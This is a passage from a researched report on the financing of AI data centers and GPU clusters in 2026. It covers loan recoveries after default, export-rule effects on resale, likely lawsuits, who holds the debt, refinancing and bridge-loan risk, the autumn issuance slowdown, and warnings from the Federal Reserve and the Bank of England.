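A price of 60 percent is more realistic for a running cluster and 35 percent for removed servers, although both figures are based on very few sales. At 35 percent, the lenders would recover about 64 cents on the dollar after expenses. If they had funded 90 percent of the servers' cost instead of 70, the debt would be $639 million, and even a sale at 60 percent would leave them $39 million short.

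The SPV still owes any shortfall, but it probably has nothing left to pay with. If the parent had guaranteed the debt and unsecured creditors recovered 20 cents on the dollar in its bankruptcy, the lenders would receive about $29 million of the $147 million shortfall. Without a guarantee, they would normally receive nothing more.

Keeping the servers running could repay the lenders in full, but it takes much longer than a sale. Suppose the customer has left and a new operator needs three months to find new customers. By then, interest has raised the debt to about $508 million. If the cluster then earns $17.5 million a month after operating costs and the operator keeps $2 million of that as its fee, the lenders need another 38 months to collect everything. The servers would be nearly five years old by then. A sale at 60 percent would repay the lenders at once, so they would probably prefer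 it. If the best offer were 35 percent, they might prefer to wait, provided they expected rents to hold up.

Delay also reduces what a sale brings in. Suppose the running cluster is worth $600 million when the SPV files for bankruptcy, $103 million more than the debt. The cluster loses $10 million of value each month, while interest adds almost $4 million a month to the debt. If the lenders receive no payments, the debt would exceed the cluster's value in seven to eight months. After a year, the cluster would be worth $480 million, and the debt with interest would be about $542 million.

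Feeley expects most of the recoverable value in failed neoclouds to be in sites with power and grid connections, and the GPUs to be priced like old inventory. That is likely if power stays scarce while chips become easier to get. This outcome would help the landlord's lenders more than GPU lenders, who usually have no claim on the site.

### How export rules limit buyers and renters

The United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips such as the H100 to China. The controls also apply to resale from one foreign country to another. A lender selling seized servers therefore has to check who the buyer is and where the machines will go before accepting the highest bid.

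A newer rule also affects renting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, since November 19, 2026, companies have needed licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Previously, Chinese AI developers could use Nvidia chips in data centers outside China without importing them.

Lenders to American operators may notice little difference in the first customer contract, because many already exclude Chinese customers. The rule matters more when the first customer leaves. A lender with a cluster in Southeast Asia, for example, might have expected to rent it to Chinese developers or sell it to a local operator that serves them. Now it may have to wait for a license or accept less money from someone else. An overseas operator could also default if the rule causes it to lose a large Chinese customer.

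Too few used clusters have been sold to measure how much these rules lower prices. In the worked loan, each drop of five percentage points in the sale price adds $50 million to the shortfall, so a fall from 35 to 30 percent would raise it from $147 million to $197 million. The rules would hurt lenders most in a slump, when American and European buyers were also cutting back.

### Who might sue whom

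Quinn Emanuel groups the possible lawsuits into nine kinds.

| Kind of dispute | Who would probably sue whom | What they would argue about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default and insolvency | Lenders against borrowers and sponsors; bankruptcy trustees against lenders and SPVs | Who controls the assets and gets paid first |
| Securities fraud | Investors against technology companies and fund managers | Debts and risks that investors say they were not told about |
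| Credit ratings | Investors and governments against rating agencies | Ratings that proved too high |
| Guarantees and other support | Bondholders against guarantors and the companies that sold the bonds | Support that does not pay out when needed |
| Value of collateral | Borrowers against lenders, and the reverse | Appraisals, demands for cash and sale prices |
| Construction and power | Tenants against developers; developers against contractors, utilities and suppliers | Who pays for delays |
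| Foreign investment | Investors against governments, in arbitration | Permits, grid access and limits on moving money |
| Take-or-pay contracts | Computing providers against customers | Whether poor or late service excuses payment |
| Environment and community | Residents and campaign groups against data center operators | Pollution, water and electricity |

Google's support for Fluidstack's lease at TeraWulf's site shows how a guarantee could lead to a dispute. If construction runs more than 180 days late, Fluidstack can end the lease, and Google's obligation would never begin. According to the memo, the bond documents mention a possible disagreement between TeraWulf and Google over when Google must pay.

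The memo uses the 2008 financial crisis to show how large the claims could become. Trustees recovered more than $36 billion from companies that had misdescribed the mortgages in their securities, and Moody's paid $864 million to settle with the US government and a group of states over its ratings.

Some of the memo's warnings fit GPU loans less well. It predicts that lenders will demand cash when chip prices fall, but the agreement for CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5 appears to have no market-value test that would let them. It also says H100 rents have fallen by roughly 70 to 90 percent since 2023, but one-year contract prices were down about 44 percent at their lowest. Its warning about cross-default, in which a default on one loan counts as a default on others, is more convincing for CoreWeave. The company guarantees several of its SPVs' loans, so one failure could bring claims against the whole group.

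Quinn Emanuel earns money from disputes like these, and the PDF of its memo, *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, is labeled "Attorney Advertising". Other firms are competing for data center work too. *Big Law sees a gold mine in data centers* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes the remark that "everybody and their brother is a digital infra and power lawyer now." The list is useful for checking contracts, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of the lawsuits are.

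### Defaults and lawsuits so far

Enforcement of a large GPU-backed loan remains untested. Before its 2025 stock market listing, CoreWeave disclosed a milder kind of default on its 2024 loan. It had broken some terms unrelated to missed payments, and the lenders waived the breaches.

Investors sued two companies in this market in January 2026, but neither lawsuit is an attempt to collect a GPU loan. Shareholders sued CoreWeave in federal court in New Jersey, claiming it had overstated its ability to meet demand. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary, the shareholders say that a Texas data center for OpenAI was months late and that CoreWeave's building partner had begun warning of delays nine months before CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast. Two days later, bondholders sued Oracle in a New York state court over an $18 billion bond sale, claiming it had concealed how much more it planned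 to borrow.

The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reported that by October investors were worried about the neoclouds' debts. Feeley quotes Elon Musk, whose company competes with neoclouds for customers and loans, as predicting that they would face "guppy-level death and consolidation".

Bitcoin miners provide the closest examples of real failures. Poolin filed for bankruptcy in New Jersey in 2026 with more than $173 million of liabilities and plans to sell its assets, according to Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump*. An older case is more like a GPU loan. In November 2022, two Iris Energy SPVs defaulted on about $100 million of debt secured on mining machines. The machines earned about $2 million a month, but the payments due were about $7 million. The lender had no recourse to the parent under the loans, and a Canadian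 court appointed a receiver for the SPVs. Iris Energy kept its powered sites, renamed itself IREN and became a neocloud.

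## Who holds the debt and how it is refinanced

Banks that arrange GPU and data center loans usually sell much of the debt to other banks, investment funds and insurers. These buyers take the loss if the borrower defaults and the collateral doesn't cover the debt. Many of the loans fall due before the project has earned enough to repay them, so the borrower will have to refinance.

### From the arranging bank to the final holders

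A large loan typically reaches its final holders like this:

1. One or more banks agree on terms with the borrower and often promise the whole amount. Bankers call this underwriting and charge a fee for it.
2. The banks offer pieces of the loan to other lenders, which is called syndication. If too few want it, the banks can raise the interest rate, lower the price or keep what they cannot sell.
3. Some buyers later sell their pieces to other investors.

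Banks including Santander and Jefferies had trouble selling a loan of about $18 billion for Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico that Oracle plans to use, according to 吳 (2026) in *AI債務市場急凍*. In September, traders quoted the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. If the banks still held all of it and sold at 90 cents, they would lose about $1.8 billion before counting their fees. Buyers worried about construction delays, the power supply and Oracle's growing debts. S&P had also downgraded Oracle in July to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating.

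The main holders want different kinds of debt, and different things can make them stop buying.

| Holder | What it usually buys | What can make it stop buying or sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks | Construction loans, bridge loans and parts of GPU loans | Loans they have failed to sell; capital rules |
| Private credit funds and business development companies (BDCs) | Mezzanine debt, GPU loans and other debt with high interest | Withdrawals by their investors; less credit from banks |
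| Life insurers | Long, fixed-rate debt with an investment-grade rating | Downgrades |
| Pension funds | Investment-grade bonds and stakes in private credit funds | Limits on each borrower or industry |
| Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) | Bonds that trade often | Withdrawals, which investors can usually make on any trading day |

In November 2026, the Federal Reserve named the holders of the riskier debt that finances data centers, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They are business development companies (BDCs), which are American investment companies that lend mainly to small and mid-sized businesses; high-yield bond funds, which buy bonds rated below investment grade; life insurers, although they prefer safer debt; and other private debt vehicles.

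A bank can sell a loan and still bear some of its risk, because banks also lend to the funds that buy such loans. Suppose a fund borrows $100 million from a bank, adds $100 million from its own investors and buys $200 million of data center debt. If the debt loses 20 percent of its value, the investors lose $40 million. The bank loses nothing, but it now has $160 million of assets behind its loan instead of $200 million, and it may ask for some of its money back. The fund would then have to sell debt while prices were falling.

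### Why an investment-grade rating matters to insurers

A life insurer collects premiums today and pays benefits decades later, so it looks for long-term debt with predictable payments. Regulators require it to hold capital against possible losses, and the amount depends heavily on the debt's rating. For an American life insurer, the basic capital requirement is about 1 percent for debt rated A3 and about 4.5 percent for debt rated Ba2. An insurer with $100 million of CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0 would need roughly $1 million of capital before other adjustments, compared with $4.5 million for the same amount of DDTL 5.0.

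If a rating is too high, the insurer will hold too little capital against the debt. Lucas (2026) reports in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* that by June 2026 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators set common standards, was examining the credit risks of data center debt. Outside analysts have trouble checking some of these ratings. For example, the rating on the notes for Valor's purchase of xAI's chips is private.

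### How one investor ends up with the same few companies

An insurer can own debt from several borrowers and still depend on one company to pay. Suppose it allows itself up to $1 billion of debt from any single borrower and buys the following:

| Debt | Legal borrower | Amount | Whose payments support it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's ordinary bonds | Meta | $800 million | Meta's |
| Hyperion bonds | Beignet Investor | $700 million | Meta's, as tenant and guarantor |
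| CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0 | CoreWeave's SPV | $500 million | Meta's, as customer |
| El Paso notes | A company set up for the project | $400 million | Meta's, as tenant and guarantor |

Each purchase is within the limit, but together they leave the insurer with $2.4 billion that depends on Meta. Some differences among the holdings help the insurer. For instance, DDTL 4.0 is a claim on servers and should be repaid long before the Hyperion bonds. But if a downgrade of Meta cut the value of all four holdings by 5 percent, the insurer would lose $120 million on paper. An insurer can avoid this concentration by setting its limits according to who pays as well as who borrows.

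Anthropic, which has no public credit rating, is also a reported customer behind DDTL 5.5, the main tenant of the Nexus campus and a large customer of SpaceX. Google's guarantee protects the senior lenders at Nexus, but lenders in the DDTL 5.5 and SpaceX deals have no such guarantee.

Index funds gain exposure automatically because most of them hold bonds in proportion to how much each company has outstanding. Lichtenberg cites Federal Reserve figures showing that advanced computing's share of the debt issued by investment-grade companies outside finance rose from less than 6 percent in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of the investment-grade total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The two shares are compatible because the Bank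 of England leaves out chip makers and data center operators and compares the hyperscalers with a broader group of companies.

Investors cannot easily plan for the supply of AI bonds. In October, *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported credit strategists' view that AI companies were straining portfolios with years of borrowing and little warning before each sale.

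### How large the market is

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 range from under $500 billion to almost $700 billion, mostly because they count different things. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Federal Reserve counts public deals and securities that large institutions can trade privately among themselves, but not securities that a company places directly with a few investors. Even the largest total therefore omits some of the private deals that finance data centers.

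Borrowers without an investment-grade rating had raised more than $107 billion by early May 2026, according to the best count, by analysts Gorbounov and Amdekar at the credit research firm Octus. That total includes money that lenders had committed but not yet paid out.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Octus | More than $107 billion | Debt of AI infrastructure companies with a high-yield rating or none, to early May 2026 |
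| Morgan Stanley | $466 billion | AI-related debt issued worldwide, January–September 2026 |
| Market estimate reported by EconoTimes | $599 billion | AI-related debt issued in 2026, as of late November |
| Federal Reserve | More than $680 billion | Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, to October |
| Federal Reserve | More than $1.1 trillion | Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding in October 2026 |

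Gorbounov and Amdekar estimate that the seven largest of the weaker borrowers may need over $400 billion more in the next four years to build the capacity they have announced. That is about $100 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole group had raised by May. In May the borrowers were already paying spreads that were high for their ratings. Their company-level borrowing was mostly through convertible bonds, which pay less interest because the holder can exchange them for shares. Only CoreWeave had sold ordinary high-yield bonds at company level.

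The $400 billion may be too low if the companies keep to their plans. Nebius's chief executive has said it has raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 gigawatts, according to *AI*, a newsletter post that collects press reports (Parekh, 2026). Nebius alone would therefore need about another $200 billion, although some could come from share sales and customer prepayments.

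### Loans that depend on a later loan

A bridge loan is short-term funding that usually lasts until the borrower can sell bonds or arrange longer debt. Bridges often run for 364 days, partly because bank capital rules have required less capital for commitments of up to a year. Refinancing risk is the chance that longer debt will be unavailable or too expensive when the bridge falls due.

*Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Nebius had signed a $3.5 billion, 364-day bridge loan with Citi by October 25, 2026. The lender's margin rises every 90 days, which gives Nebius a reason to refinance early. If the bond market stays difficult, Nebius will pay more while it waits.

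Core Scientific has borrowed $925 million under the 364-day bridge loan, which the parent company guarantees. Together, the three increases in the loan's spread would add about $11.6 million a year to the interest on that sum. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the company can borrow another $200 million only while its market value is at least $3 billion. A fall in its share price could therefore cut off that money when selling shares to repay the bridge would also be most expensive.

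Higher interest rates can leave a borrower short of money even if its project has gone well. The owners of the $2.2 billion building in the earlier example need to repay a $1.54 billion construction loan, which they planned to refinance at 6 percent.

| Interest rate on the new loan | Loan that the rent can support | Compared with the construction loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | $1.62 billion | $80 million more |
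| 7% | $1.52 billion | $22 million short |
| 8% | $1.43 billion | $113 million short |

At 8 percent, the owners would have to put in another $113 million even though the building was finished, leased and earning the expected rent. They could avoid that by leaving a balloon payment at the end of the new loan, but then they would face the same risk when that payment came due.

Most GPU loans have less refinancing risk than bridge loans, construction loans or the unsecured bonds of neoclouds, because the customer's payments reduce the debt every month or quarter. A neocloud that cannot refinance its own bonds could still endanger the loans of the SPVs that depend on it.

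### The slowdown of autumn 2026

AI companies sold $113 billion of debt in June 2026 and about $23 billion in September, a fall of 80 percent. Several news outlets repeated these figures, which 高 attributes to Morgan Stanley in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来* for Wallstreetcn. AI companies sold no bonds in the American investment-grade market in September.

The September fall looks less extreme against the rest of the year. Companies issued an average of about $52 billion a month from January to September, and September's total was less than half of that. It was the second-lowest month of 2026, and the market had already recovered from the lowest. The nine-month total of $466 billion was more than twice the $216 billion issued in all of 2025.

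Morgan Stanley called the slowdown a pause and gave three reasons. Large companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year. Permits, power shortages and local politics were holding up new data centers. Interest rates had risen so quickly that some projects had to renegotiate their terms. The bank expected more borrowing in the fourth quarter, but no return to the pace of the first half.

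Morgan Stanley earns fees from arranging this debt, which gives it an incentive to be optimistic, but other evidence supports its second explanation for the fall. Parekh cites a count by the data firm RegLayer of at least 47 large data center projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. Construction lenders usually wait for permits, so part of the fall came from borrowers who were not ready rather than lenders who refused to lend.

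#### October's problems

Investors' doubts were most visible at CoreWeave. In the week of October 12, its shares lost almost a quarter of their value and the yield on one of its unsecured bonds rose above 15 percent, according to Parekh, citing the *Financial Times* and Axios. CoreWeave had sold unsecured notes at 9.625 percent in June. Replacing $5 billion of such debt at 15 percent would add about $270 million a year in interest.

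*The New York Times* reported that bond prices implied a more than 60 percent chance that CoreWeave would fail to meet its obligations. The real chance is probably lower, because bond prices also reflect the extra return investors demand for holding risky debt. CoreWeave's chief executive called the price moves irrational, and the shares recovered somewhat after Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the company.

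Other companies had trouble raising money in the same month:

- **ZanKore.** Banks underwrote a $3.1 billion loan for this Indonesian project in September but missed their October target for selling it. Nvidia is supposed to buy capacity that ZanKore cannot sell, but Cape Fear Advisors reports that the terms of that contract are unfinished.
- **SB Energy.** The developer of OpenAI's Ohio campus put its stock market listing on hold. According to Parekh, it needs $174 billion of capital and has not yet completed a data center.
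- **Firmus.** This neocloud canceled its listing, with up to $550 million of prepayments for chips due by December, as Second Order by TKN reports.

The failed listings also affect lenders, because a company that cannot sell shares has to raise the money for its part of each project elsewhere or build less.

#### Closed or only selective

Some borrowers were still raising debt in September and October, although in late October Second Order by TKN described the market for neoclouds as shut, with high-yield investors waiting until after the American midterm elections on November 3. In September, Amazon raised £4.25 billion in the British market, and Crusoe borrowed about $500 million. SoftBank sold about $10 billion of bonds rated below investment grade, so high-yield investors were still buying from a borrower they knew well. Lambda closed its $1 billion loan on October 1. On October 27, Ehsan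 (2026) reported in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* that corporate bond sales had passed the record set during the pandemic.

The notes for SpaceX's chip lease raised about $44 billion in November, nearly twice what all AI companies combined raised in September. In early December, Amazon completed a sale of convertible notes that pay only 0.75 percent interest, and Core Scientific obtained its bridge loan.

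Cape Fear Advisors also lists financings that had not closed or paid out by December 5, including ZanKore. SB Energy's power plants were waiting for a government funding agreement, and Nscale, another neocloud, had not confirmed the $1 billion it expected from Nvidia around November 16. Fermi still had only a non-binding letter of intent from a tenant. These financings relied on a promise or approval that had not yet arrived, whereas the deals that closed mostly relied on a company that could already pay.

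The evidence therefore suggests that the market is selective rather than closed, but the difference may matter little to a young company without a strong customer or guarantor. If lenders charged 15 percent on the $700 million GPU loan in the earlier example, the monthly payment would rise from $15.8 million to $17.9 million. The cluster's income would then be 1.23 times the payment, below the 1.35 times that DDTL 5.5 requires. The operator could still borrow, but it would get a smaller loan and need more of its own money.

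The recovery is also recent and depends heavily on SpaceX. One very large sale does not prove that a neocloud could sell long-term bonds on terms it could afford.

### What supervisors said about losses spreading

The Federal Reserve included a section on data center debt in its *Financial Stability Report* for the first time on November 13, 2026. It found that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved. That is far more than banks could plausibly lose, because it includes exposure to large technology companies and utilities as well as to developers, SPVs and private credit funds.

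The report also counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that seven large companies do not record as debt. About $1 trillion was for leases that had not started, and the rest was for guarantees and contracts such as take-or-pay agreements. The total is undiscounted and is the most the companies could have to pay over many years. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from company filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up about 4 percent. That is roughly $120 billion, and Nvidia's Ohio guaranty could account for most of it. The other commitments are mostly for buildings and equipment that the companies plan to use themselves.

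The Bank of England estimated hyperscalers' possible exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt they have already issued (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). Adding the seven companies' roughly $800 billion of debt to the Federal Reserve's figure gives about $3.8 trillion, so the two central banks' estimates are broadly similar, although they cover different groups of companies.

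Supervisors also worried that losses could spread from one lender to another. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to reach others. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned on November 16 that selloffs could be worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides." If investors cannot tell which funds hold a failing borrower's debt, they may withdraw from all of them.

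Some holders were already under pressure. According to Yicai's summary of the Federal Reserve's report, BDC prices had fallen, funds were limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than coming in. Weaker AI companies need these lenders, among others, for refinancing. The largest life insurers had high debts relative to their capital by historical standards, which left them less room to absorb losses. Banks were in better condition, with capital close to historical highs.

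The Federal Reserve surveyed 23 contacts at banks, funds and other firms in September and October, and 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring. Some were thinking of high share prices or AI-driven cyberattacks, so the answers do not measure concern about data center debt alone.

The autumn was only a mild test of these warnings, because no large AI borrower defaulted. The Bank of England found that trouble had spread little between markets and that the British financial system had been resilient. The Bank is also running an exercise on how private markets would behave under stress, and EconoTimes reports that it plans to publish the full results in the second quarter of 2027.
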